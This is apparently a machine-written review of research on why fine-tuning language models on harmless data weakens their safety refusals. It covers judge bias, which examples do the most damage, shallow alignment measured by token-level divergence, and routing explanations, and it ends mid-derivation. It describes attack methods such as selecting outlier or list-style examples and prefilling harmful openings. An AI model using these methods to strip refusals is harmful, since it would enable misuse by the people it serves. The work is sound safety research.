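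Some of the apparent change in safety after fine-tuning may come from the judge, because fine-tuning often changes a model's style on purpose and style can affect a judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied superficial features such as apologetic or wordy phrasing, and found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to sway.

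The multiple-choice results of Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues are an extreme example. Models trained to answer with one letter or one word often answered harmful requests the same way. A Llama 8B model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard 3 marked the reply unsafe. Llama Guard 3 also marked many of a Qwen 4B model's one-letter replies unsafe. These replies wouldn't help anyone commit a crime, so Llama Guard 3 was counting a reduced ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

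The researchers therefore recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a separate language model, alongside the harmfulness rate. High perplexity is a sign that the replies may be incoherent. Reading a sample of them is an even simpler check.

Judges are also less dependable on some subjects. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge replies written by GPT-4o-mini. The judges agreed fairly closely on violence and crime. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies unsafe and the other judges did not. Someone fine-tuning a financial or legal assistant could therefore get opposite results depending on the judge.

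### Why refusal and harm give different results

Xie and colleagues count a request as fulfilled if the reply has substantial content that directly helps with it, even if the model apologizes first. They count everything else as a refusal, including nonsense, the answer "FALSE", and replies that begin with "Sure" but contain nothing useful. A harm evaluation instead measures whether the content is dangerous, so a reply that engages with a harmful request, explains the risks and suggests where to get help can pass.

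Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to models trained on Alpaca, which were less likely to give incoherent replies. The fulfilment rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate. In Llama 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while fulfilment rose overall. This may partly explain why Fraser and colleagues, who counted fulfilled requests, found no recovery with longer training, although their training settings also differed.

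Replies that count as fulfilling a harmful request vary greatly in how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues scored replies to requests for hate speech with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. When asked for insults to use on a relative, a fine-tuned Llama model made an odd remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, and a fine-tuned Mistral model wrote a list of slurs, which scored 0.90. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both replies as fulfilling the request. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, but it also wrote a death threat, behaviour the researchers did not see in the original model.

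Even judges that score the degree of harm need a threshold, and Qi and colleagues set theirs much higher than Yong and Bach did. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers apply either threshold.

### Testing a model trained on opinions or values

Developers who fine-tune a model to express opinions may want it to stop declining some political requests. Qi's test counts this as a loss of safety, because 30 of its 330 requests concern political campaigning. If a model went from declining all 30 to fulfilling them, its harmfulness rate would rise by 9 percentage points, even if it still refused every request for malware. Promotion of political beliefs is also one of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, and the same change there would add about 2 points.

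A useful test would therefore score hazard refusal and opinion avoidance separately. The hazard list should contain requests that nearly all developers prohibit, as Beyer and colleagues recommend for safety tests. The opinion list should contain contested questions, and the judge should record whether the model takes a side, sets out the arguments or declines. Some political requests still belong on the hazard list. For example, a model should refuse the SORRY-Bench request for a message threatening someone to stop them from voting, whatever the model's political leaning.

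The test should also measure over-refusal. XSTest does this with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so their results can't show whether Qwen 4B got better at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones or just refused more of both.

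The original model should take the same test as the fine-tuned one, with the same system prompt, format, temperature and judge. A second control would be a copy of the original model, fine-tuned on neutral text of similar length and format for the same number of training steps. If refusal rates fall by the same amount in both fine-tuned models, the values in the data probably did not cause the drop.

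As a related control, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' answers. They concluded that the loss came mainly from the new content or format, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. If the model was in fact the base version, another possible reason for the difference is that its own answers would have taught it little about following instructions.

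The tester should train each version of the value-tuned model several times and sample several replies to each request at the temperature users will have. This is expensive, but Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand when a new method may change how a model writes. That advice suits value fine-tuning because a judge that worked on the original model may wrongly score replies written in a new moral or political voice.

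### Checks by fine-tuning services

Some companies test customers' fine-tuned models before letting customers use them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service. Before training, Azure scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content. If the model produces them too often, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the final verdict.

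This should catch some serious failures, but the four categories do not explicitly include malware or fraud, where Qi and colleagues found some of the largest losses. A model also passes whenever it is below a fixed limit, even if it was much safer before fine-tuning.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. One category is propaganda, which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for ideology that violates its policies. An ideologically fine-tuned model could therefore fail because of its opinions even if it still refuses all hazardous requests. OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, which helps distinguish this case from a loss of refusals, and advises customers to run their own tests too.

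This evaluation took about 13 minutes in the log that Fraser and colleagues published. Its results have not always been consistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reported that one model passed the check and a later one failed, though both were trained on the same data with the same seed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

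OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page says that the company stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and that existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

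## Which harmless examples do the most damage, and how few are enough

Two harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects on a model's refusals. In one experiment, a model trained on 1,000 examples from Dolly gave harmful replies to 1.5% of harmful requests, while a copy trained on 1,000 others from Dolly did so for 85%. The riskier examples often have long, open-ended or list-like answers, and some teach a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. A hundred examples can do serious damage, but mainly when researchers pick them for that purpose.

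### Equal size, unequal damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, removed entries with harmful content or refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 of the remaining examples. Some sets were chosen at random, and others held the examples that most resembled answers to harmful requests. The researchers measured resemblance using either the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or gradients (the direction in which training on an example would move the weights). They then sent each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-3.5 gave the top harmfulness score of 5.

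The original model fulfilled none of the requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it fulfilled 13.0%, averaged over five runs. The examples chosen by representation raised the rate to 71.0%, and those chosen by gradient raised it to 66.5%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, and training on the full Alpaca dataset raised it to 34.6%.

Resemblance to harmful data did not predict damage well by itself. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, the least similar did slightly more damage than the most similar. The ranking worked only when they also measured how far each example was from a refusal. An example's effect may depend more on how strongly it pulls the model away from refusing than on how much it resembles harmful text.

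*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea more directly. It compared a model's internal state when it fulfils a harmful request with its state when it refuses, and scored each training example by how far its answer would shift the model towards complying. The score predicted the damage well. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with a related measure.

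The table gives harmfulness rates for the original models and for models trained on random, high-risk or low-risk examples. The figures from He and colleagues are for their gradient method. The other figures come from HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Study | Model | Data | Examples | Original | Random | Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 100 | 0% | 13.0% | 66.5% | 3.8% |
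| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 100 | 0% | 8.2% | 53.3% | 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 1,000 | 9.5% | 13.0% | 85.0% | 1.5% |

In the last three rows, fine-tuning on the low-risk examples lowered the model's rate below its starting value, though some of the drop may be over-refusal.

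The figures in the random column are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples and measured a rate of 51.0%, while Zhang and colleagues report 13.0% for the same model, benchmark and judge. Differences in training settings probably explain much of the gap. Comparing high-risk and low-risk examples within one study gives more reliable evidence.

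Examples that are risky for one model are often risky for others, though less so. Fine-tuning on the set that He and colleagues chose using Llama-2-7b-Chat's representations raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful replies to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for a random set. Gemma 7B's rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. The effect may be smaller still on newer models. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on a similarly chosen set, and their replies averaged only 1.59 and 1.04 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

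Guo and colleagues dispute that the choice of examples matters much. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 examples ranked as most in conflict with safety weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on 100 ranked as least in conflict or on 100 random ones. They conclude that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to weaken refusals. Their main analysis uses a model aligned on a research dataset, not a company's finished chat model. If the research model's refusals were more fragile, almost any training might have broken them, hiding differences between datasets.

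### What the risky examples look like

Many of the high-risk examples that He and colleagues identified were lists or mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 separately on 100 random list examples from Alpaca and 100 random mathematics examples. The lists raised its harmfulness rate to 39.4% and the mathematics to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a random mixture. The format itself seems to matter, because the same mixture raised the rate to 55.5% when its answers were written as lists.

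Training on a hundred random problems from a grade-school mathematics dataset raised the rate to 41.0%, while the model's accuracy on such problems rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. This result may depend on the older model or the very small dataset, because Llama 8B's refusals barely changed when Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained it on grade-school mathematics.

Long, structured answers are another warning sign. Li and colleagues found that about 28% of Alpaca's answers make their points one by one, compared with 52% to 87% of the 1,000 riskiest examples, depending on the model. The risky answers were also about two and a half times as long as the average. The researchers suggest that refusals are usually short, so training on long, structured answers works against the habit of refusing.

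The type of task also matters. In Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and open questions were much more common in the high-risk data than in the low-risk data. Classifying text, extracting facts and answering questions about a supplied passage were mostly low-risk. A developer building a tool that pulls dates out of contracts may therefore have less to worry about than one building a general adviser.

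However, extremely short answers can be just as damaging. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers, examples with an unusually strong influence on the model's weights. Over 90% of the outliers they first found had answers only a few words long. Llama-2 became very harmful after training on 100 answers of fewer than four tokens, but it also became nearly useless. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one such model replied only "Cocaine."

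Guan and colleagues then corrected for length and got examples with fuller answers. Training on 100 of these from Alpaca raised the average harmfulness score on Qi's 330 requests from 1.18 to 3.47 out of 5. The score was 1.13 after training on 100 random examples and 3.55 after training on 100 openly harmful ones.

Length alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. Lists and one-word answers may both be risky because they change how a reply begins, and refusals depend heavily on the opening words. The next section discusses this explanation.

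Uniform data may be riskier than varied data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples and trained Llama-2 on 100 examples from a group of list questions. Those examples did about 16% more damage than the ones selected by He and colleagues' method. The researchers think the model overfits to narrow data.

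Hsiung and colleagues also suspected that fine-tuning weakens refusals more when the new data resembles the original safety data. They tested this by safety-training Llama-2 base models on 5,000 examples, then fine-tuning them on Alpaca. The harmfulness rate was 44.7% when the safety examples were the ones most like Alpaca and 39.7% when they were the least like it. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than either, at 56.3%, so similarity explains at most part of the loss.

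Pandey and colleagues studied ordinary specialist datasets and linked weaker safeguards to the length of the prompts, their emotional tone and the variety of their vocabulary. The safeguards weakened only slightly in that study, so these links are tentative.

Ordinary content filters will not find these examples. Guan and colleagues ran their 100 outliers through three safety classifiers, which flagged none of them. A developer would do better to look at the form of the answers and test the model after training.

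Removing the riskiest examples reduces the damage but leaves much of it. Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 on 10,000 Dolly examples raised its HarmBench rate from 9.5% to 80.0%. Without the riskiest fifth of the data, the rate still rose to 37.5%. When Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from coding, medical and mathematics datasets, the harmfulness rate fell by at most 6 points compared with a random baseline. The damage seems to come from many mildly risky examples as well as a few very risky ones.

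### When answering harmless questions weakens refusals

Training a model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, as a way to reduce over-refusal, teaches it to comply where it used to refuse. Openly harmful training data teaches the same shift. Wang and colleagues studied when this shift carries over to harmful requests. They reworded harmless instructions so that the model tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers.

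The first experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, shows that the shift away from refusal carries over to harmful requests when the model initially refuses the training questions and can't learn to answer them just by ignoring alarming wording. Before training, the model refused 94% of the questions in one dataset and 91% in another. After training on the first, it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests, but after training on the second it failed to refuse 69%. The alarming wording in the first dataset was easy to isolate, so the model could learn to ignore it and keep its other refusals, which wasn't possible with the second dataset.

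Preventing the model from learning a narrow rule as a shortcut was not enough by itself. The training also had to change its behaviour a lot. In a third dataset without a shortcut, the model had refused only 33% of the questions before training, so it had less to change, and afterwards it failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

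A second experiment varied only the size of the shift. The researchers wrote four versions of the same 100 questions and paired them with identical answers. The original model refused these versions 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the average harmfulness of the model's replies to harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. With the original wording it was 1.00, the lowest possible score. This is good evidence that the same answer can be safe to train on for one question and risky for another, depending on how the model would have responded before training.

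After training on 1,000 rewritten examples, Llama 3.1 stopped refusing 94% of harmful requests. However, the average harmfulness score was 2.82, compared with 4.64 after openly harmful training and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, so many of the answers were still not very dangerous. The model's refusal rate on new harmless questions hardly changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%, so it had not simply broken down.

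It is less certain that the direction of the shift is the cause. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained models to refuse the same rewritten questions. These models never complied with a harmful request, but they also refused 67% to 100% of ordinary harmless ones, so the researchers call the test unresolved.

Other work suggests that a model can learn to answer more harmless questions and still refuse hazardous ones, at least if its training also covers harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared several styles of reply for safety training. Models trained on replies that gave reasons for declining but no statement of refusal answered many more harmless questions that looked harmful, and they still complied with few harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes answers to harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in safety training, to teach the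 model to tell them apart from harmful ones.

### Political questions that a model used to avoid

These results suggest a risk for political fine-tuning, although none of the experiments tested it. A developer might use harmless data to train a model to give direct opinions on political questions it usually declines. This training replaces refusals with answers. If the model learns to refuse less in general, and not only on political questions, its refusals of hazardous requests could weaken too.

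One reason to expect this is that safety datasets can teach both kinds of refusal in the same words. In an example that Guan and colleagues reproduce from one such dataset, a user asks for an argument that a celebrity is an idiot, and the target reply apologizes and says that the model cannot form opinions. Another reason is that questions asking for an opinion also appear in high-risk data. One high-risk Dolly example that Zhang and colleagues print pairs the question "What are your views on parenting?" with a long personal answer.

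But political questions are usually easy to recognize by their subject. A model might learn a narrow rule, such as giving opinions on public policy, and keep its other refusals, much as the model in the experiment above learned to ignore alarming wording. This would be easier for the many models that, as Frank found, represent political sensitivity and danger separately. A few of the rewritten questions in Wang and colleagues' dataset touch on politics, including Lincoln's election and trade protection, but the answers explain the subject without taking a side, so they do not show whether training a model to give political opinions would weaken its other refusals.

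If the inference is right, the damage should depend on the starting model, because one that avoids most political questions has to change much more than one that already answers nearly all of them. A developer can check this before training by giving the original model the questions in the dataset and counting how many it declines. If it declines many, the developer has reason to test refusals of hazardous requests with particular care.

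### How few examples are enough

The smallest datasets in this research contain ten examples. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes a deliberate attack that uses ten harmless questions, and Qi and colleagues had already used ten examples to turn models into obedient agents. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that another deliberately designed attack lowered safety scores by more than 60% on average, and that plain fine-tuning on harmless data did not have the same effect. These results show what an attacker could do, but a developer is unlikely to produce such a dataset by accident.

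Fine-tuning on 100 selected examples is also unlike most real projects. He and colleagues went through their examples five times in batches of 20, so they updated the weights only 25 times. Their learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for the full Alpaca dataset. Guan and colleagues point out that a model trained on so few examples would usually do its job badly and that users would abandon it. In their tests, the model's score for general ability fell from 5.40 to 3.61 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples.

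Two further experiments used more realistic arrangements. In the first, Llama-2 trained on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 medical questions. Its average harmfulness score ended between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate, compared with 1.31 after the medical questions alone. In the second, outliers made up 1% of a dataset of about 2,000 examples, and the model still became noticeably more harmful, especially with small batches. Both experiments depend on someone deliberately choosing the outliers, but they show that a larger dataset does not automatically cancel the effect of a few outliers.

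Wang and colleagues also mixed the rewritten questions with ordinary examples. When rewritten questions made up 300 of 1,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests. With 1,000 rewritten questions and 2,000 ordinary examples, a similar share, it failed to refuse 56% or 96%, depending on the ordinary data. The number of rewritten questions may therefore matter more than their share, although the two experiments also used different ordinary data.

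With unselected data, small datasets did less damage than large ones. Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples and 34.6% after the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's rate was 13.0% after 1,000 random Dolly examples and 80.0% after 10,000, with the same number of passes through the data. With selected examples, by contrast, Guan and colleagues found that harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined, probably because a larger selection has to include less damaging ones. The 100-example experiments therefore help identify which kinds of data are risky, but they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary fine-tuning project will weaken a model's refusals.

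Some real projects use only hundreds of examples, as Pandey and colleagues did for law and cybersecurity, and datasets that teach a political position can be similarly small. In datasets this small, the form of the answers and how the model previously behaved on the same questions probably matter more than the number of examples.

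## Why refusals weaken when no training example attacks them

Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and several can be true at once. The best evidence is that short training runs weaken refusals by changing the first few words of the reply, on which a refusal heavily depends. The first few updates can change those words before the model has learned much of its new task. Long runs can also gradually weaken refusals, sometimes along with much of the model's general knowledge. There is less evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness directly oppose each other, or that refusals weaken because the new data overlap with the original safety data.

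### Forgetting

When a neural network learns a new task, training changes its weights to reduce the loss on that task, and older skills that depend on the same weights can get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested it as one possible reason for the weakened refusals they had measured. The fine-tuning loss has no term for refusals, so training does not correct the weights when refusals start to weaken.

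Forgetting alone would make refusals fade gradually, and other skills missing from the data would fade at a similar pace. Some long runs fit this pattern. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Its harmfulness rate on Qi's 330 requests rose from 6.2% to 71.2%. The model also lost much of its general knowledge, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

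But the models' refusals weakened long before their knowledge did. After 100 examples, the harmfulness rate was already 75.4%, while the MMLU score was still 55.0%. In Qwen2.5 7B, 100 examples raised the harmfulness rate from 7.3% to 63.6% and lowered the MMLU score only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports an even more abrupt loss. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on two narrow, harmless tasks, summarizing chats and writing database queries. Ten updates on the first task raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and ten on the second raised it from 1.5% to 13.6%. After more than 600 updates, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in less than 2% of the run.

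Refusals seem more fragile than other things a model learns late. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on news articles, which raised its score for recalling them from 32.1 to 39.4. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered the score only to 37.9. Two versions of Qwen2.5 with extra refusal training fulfilled none of the harmful requests at first, but after training on the same 100 examples they fulfilled 67.5% and 72.4%. Forgetting explains why nothing stops the loss of refusals, but not why the model loses them so early and so fast.

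### Tension between helpfulness and harmlessness

Qi and colleagues also suggested in 2023 that the two aims of alignment training, answering questions and declining harmful ones, conflict. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues of preference models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. Preference models trained mainly to recognize helpfulness became worse at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on thousands of helpful answers with no refusals among them might therefore make a model more willing to answer all kinds of requests, including harmful ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that such trade-offs exist but describes current knowledge of them as limited.

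If this account is right, general assistant data should weaken refusals more than narrow technical data does, and the effect should be strongest when the model learns to answer questions it used to decline. Wang and colleagues support the second prediction with their finding that a model trained to answer harmless questions it once refused can start answering harmful ones too.

Seawell and colleagues tested something close to the first prediction. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model whose training included 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 Dolly examples and another on 5,000 programming examples, with the same settings. On 30 English questions about animals, the starting model scored 60.2% for compassion, the Dolly copy 35.7% and the programming copy 65.2%. Training on programming examples also did better in a second comparison,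 which used reinforcement learning and a different helpfulness dataset.

However, the test measures the values a reply expresses, so it doesn't show what happened to refusals. The result was also less general than it looked. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the programming copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the lead disappeared once the researchers included questions in Malay and Hindi.

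Direct evidence about refusals often goes against the first prediction. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on a narrow task, summarizing chats, removed many of its refusals. In experiments by He and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on 100 general instructions.

The argument also has a gap, because a model could answer every harmless question and refuse every harmful one. The two aims conflict only if what the model learns from harmless requests carries over to harmful ones. Shallow alignment suggests how this might happen.

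### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

To measure how far into a reply the training reaches, the researchers took harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each token of the answer, they compared the aligned model's predictions with those of its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

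$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The aligned models were very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but when given the first few tokens of one, they continued it much as the base models would.

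Changing how the replies began confirmed this. The Llama-2 base model fulfilled 68.6% of the harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned model fulfilled 42.1% of the requests when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

Ordinary alignment training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse from the first words. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through.

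Fine-tuning may not have to change much to weaken a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a harmful request a refusal opening has probability 0.98 and a compliant opening 0.01. The log-odds of refusal over compliance are then $\ln(0.98/0.01) \approx 4.6$. If fine-tuning shifts the log-odds by 4.6 towards compliance, each opening has a probability of about 0.495. If the rest of the answer follows the opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 1% to almost 50%. A shift half as large would raise it to only about 9%. If the model always picks the most probable opening, it keeps refusing this request until the shift passes 4.6, and then complies every time.

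If the model could also switch to a refusal later, with a 20% chance at each of the next 20 tokens, only about 1% of the harmful answers would continue without a refusal ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). The overall chance of a harmful answer would then be about 0.6%, even if the two openings were equally likely.

Harmless data can cause such a shift because it often changes how replies begin. Llama-2-7b-Chat assigns very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" for ordinary requests, but replies in a summarization dataset start with the summary itself. This makes the loss on the first tokens large, so the first updates are large too. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these updates also disrupt how refusals begin.

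Shallow alignment would help explain why training on lists and one-word answers is so risky, since both change the start of a reply. For example, the random Alpaca sample used by He and colleagues did far more damage when its answers were written as lists. The questions were the same, and a list is not obviously more helpful than a paragraph, so this result favours shallow alignment over the helpfulness account.

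A control experiment on warm-up also supports the idea. Warm-up means starting a run with very small updates and gradually increasing them. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a training objective that keeps the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions. After training on chat summaries, the harmfulness rate was 23.4% with ordinary training and 3.2% with this constraint plus 10 steps of warm-up. Warm-up alone lowered the rate to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%. For training on database queries, either measure was enough by itself.

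The researchers credit most of their method's success to the constraint. That is right for openly harmful training data, where warm-up alone made no difference, but their results on harmless data suggest that the size of the first updates was responsible. The explanation may therefore be less specific to the opening words than they propose, because small first updates could protect other parts of the model too.

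Gemma's refusals are just as formulaic as Llama-2's, yet its harmfulness rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on summaries and to 2.8% after training on queries. The researchers used a learning rate a quarter as large for Gemma, which may explain the small increases. Shallow alignment makes a sudden loss of refusals possible, but whether it happens also depends on the training settings.

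How far into an answer safety training reaches also depends on the alignment method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Preference training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, so the gain extended past the opening of the answer.

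Deeper alignment seems to help refusals survive later fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2 further safety training on 256 harmful requests, teaching it to refuse even when its answer had begun harmfully. Training on chat summaries then raised its harmfulness rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. Some of that benefit may have come from the extra safety data rather than the greater depth.

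### Routing

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. According to Guo and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal.

Their geometric evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive an output is to small changes in the weights. For one block of weights $b$, they estimate it as

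$$F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{\theta_b} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful requests, $y_i$ is a refusal of it, and $\theta_b$ are the weights in the block. The gradient $g_i$ records how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of the refusal. The largest eigenvalue of $F_b$, which the researchers call sharpness, is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

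Before the extra refusal training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reversed some of that reduction, but only near the output. In one weight matrix in the last layer, sharpness increased 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow path near the output, which small updates can easily disturb.

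A simpler explanation is that the increase in sharpness may be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. When a model gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the gradient of its log-probability and the sharpness are both close to zero. The gradient generally grows as the refusal becomes less likely.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to each layer, a technique that converts the layer's intermediate results into scores for possible next tokens. At the start of a reply, the aligned model's scores for refusal words overtook those for compliant words in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. This is good evidence that some of the tendency to refuse remained.

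In a further test, researchers copied a layer's output from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is unsurprising, because almost no computation remains after that layer, so the copy practically replaced the model's final output. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that fine-tuning had changed what the later layers do.

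If fine-tuning disturbs only the link between recognizing harm and refusing, a developer should be able to repair it without reteaching the model what is harmful. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the harmfulness rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Beginning the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

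However, the phrase's success does not show that the original safety training survived, because a similar phrase worked on the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training. Models may continue an apology with a refusal because people usually do. Recovery from 10 examples is stronger evidence, but the researchers would need to give the same examples to a model without refusal training to show that the fine-tuned model was recovering its earlier refusal behavior rather than learning it anew.

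Other studies support the idea that a model can recognize harm without refusing. Yong and Bach's reasoning models could still recognize that the requests they fulfilled were harmful. Partway through a harmful answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal signal of harm at those markers became clearer as the answer went on.

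Still, the training probably changes more than routing. The same 100 examples that broke Llama 3.1's refusals also lowered its MMLU score by more than 13 points.

### Overlap with the safety data

The overlap account says that new training interferes most with refusals when it resembles the original safety training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give it a mathematical form. In their main setting, the developer trains on the new task and on safety data together, choosing weights $\theta$ to minimize

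$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y\sim \mu_f(x)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \hat D,\; y\sim \hat\mu(x)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Prompts for the new task come from the distribution $D_f$, and their target answers come from $\mu_f(x)$. The safety data have prompts from $\hat D$ and answers from $\hat\mu(x)$. The weight on the safety data is $\lambda \ge 0$.

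The capability gap $G_f$ is the model's average loss on the new task minus the lowest loss possible. The main bound on it is

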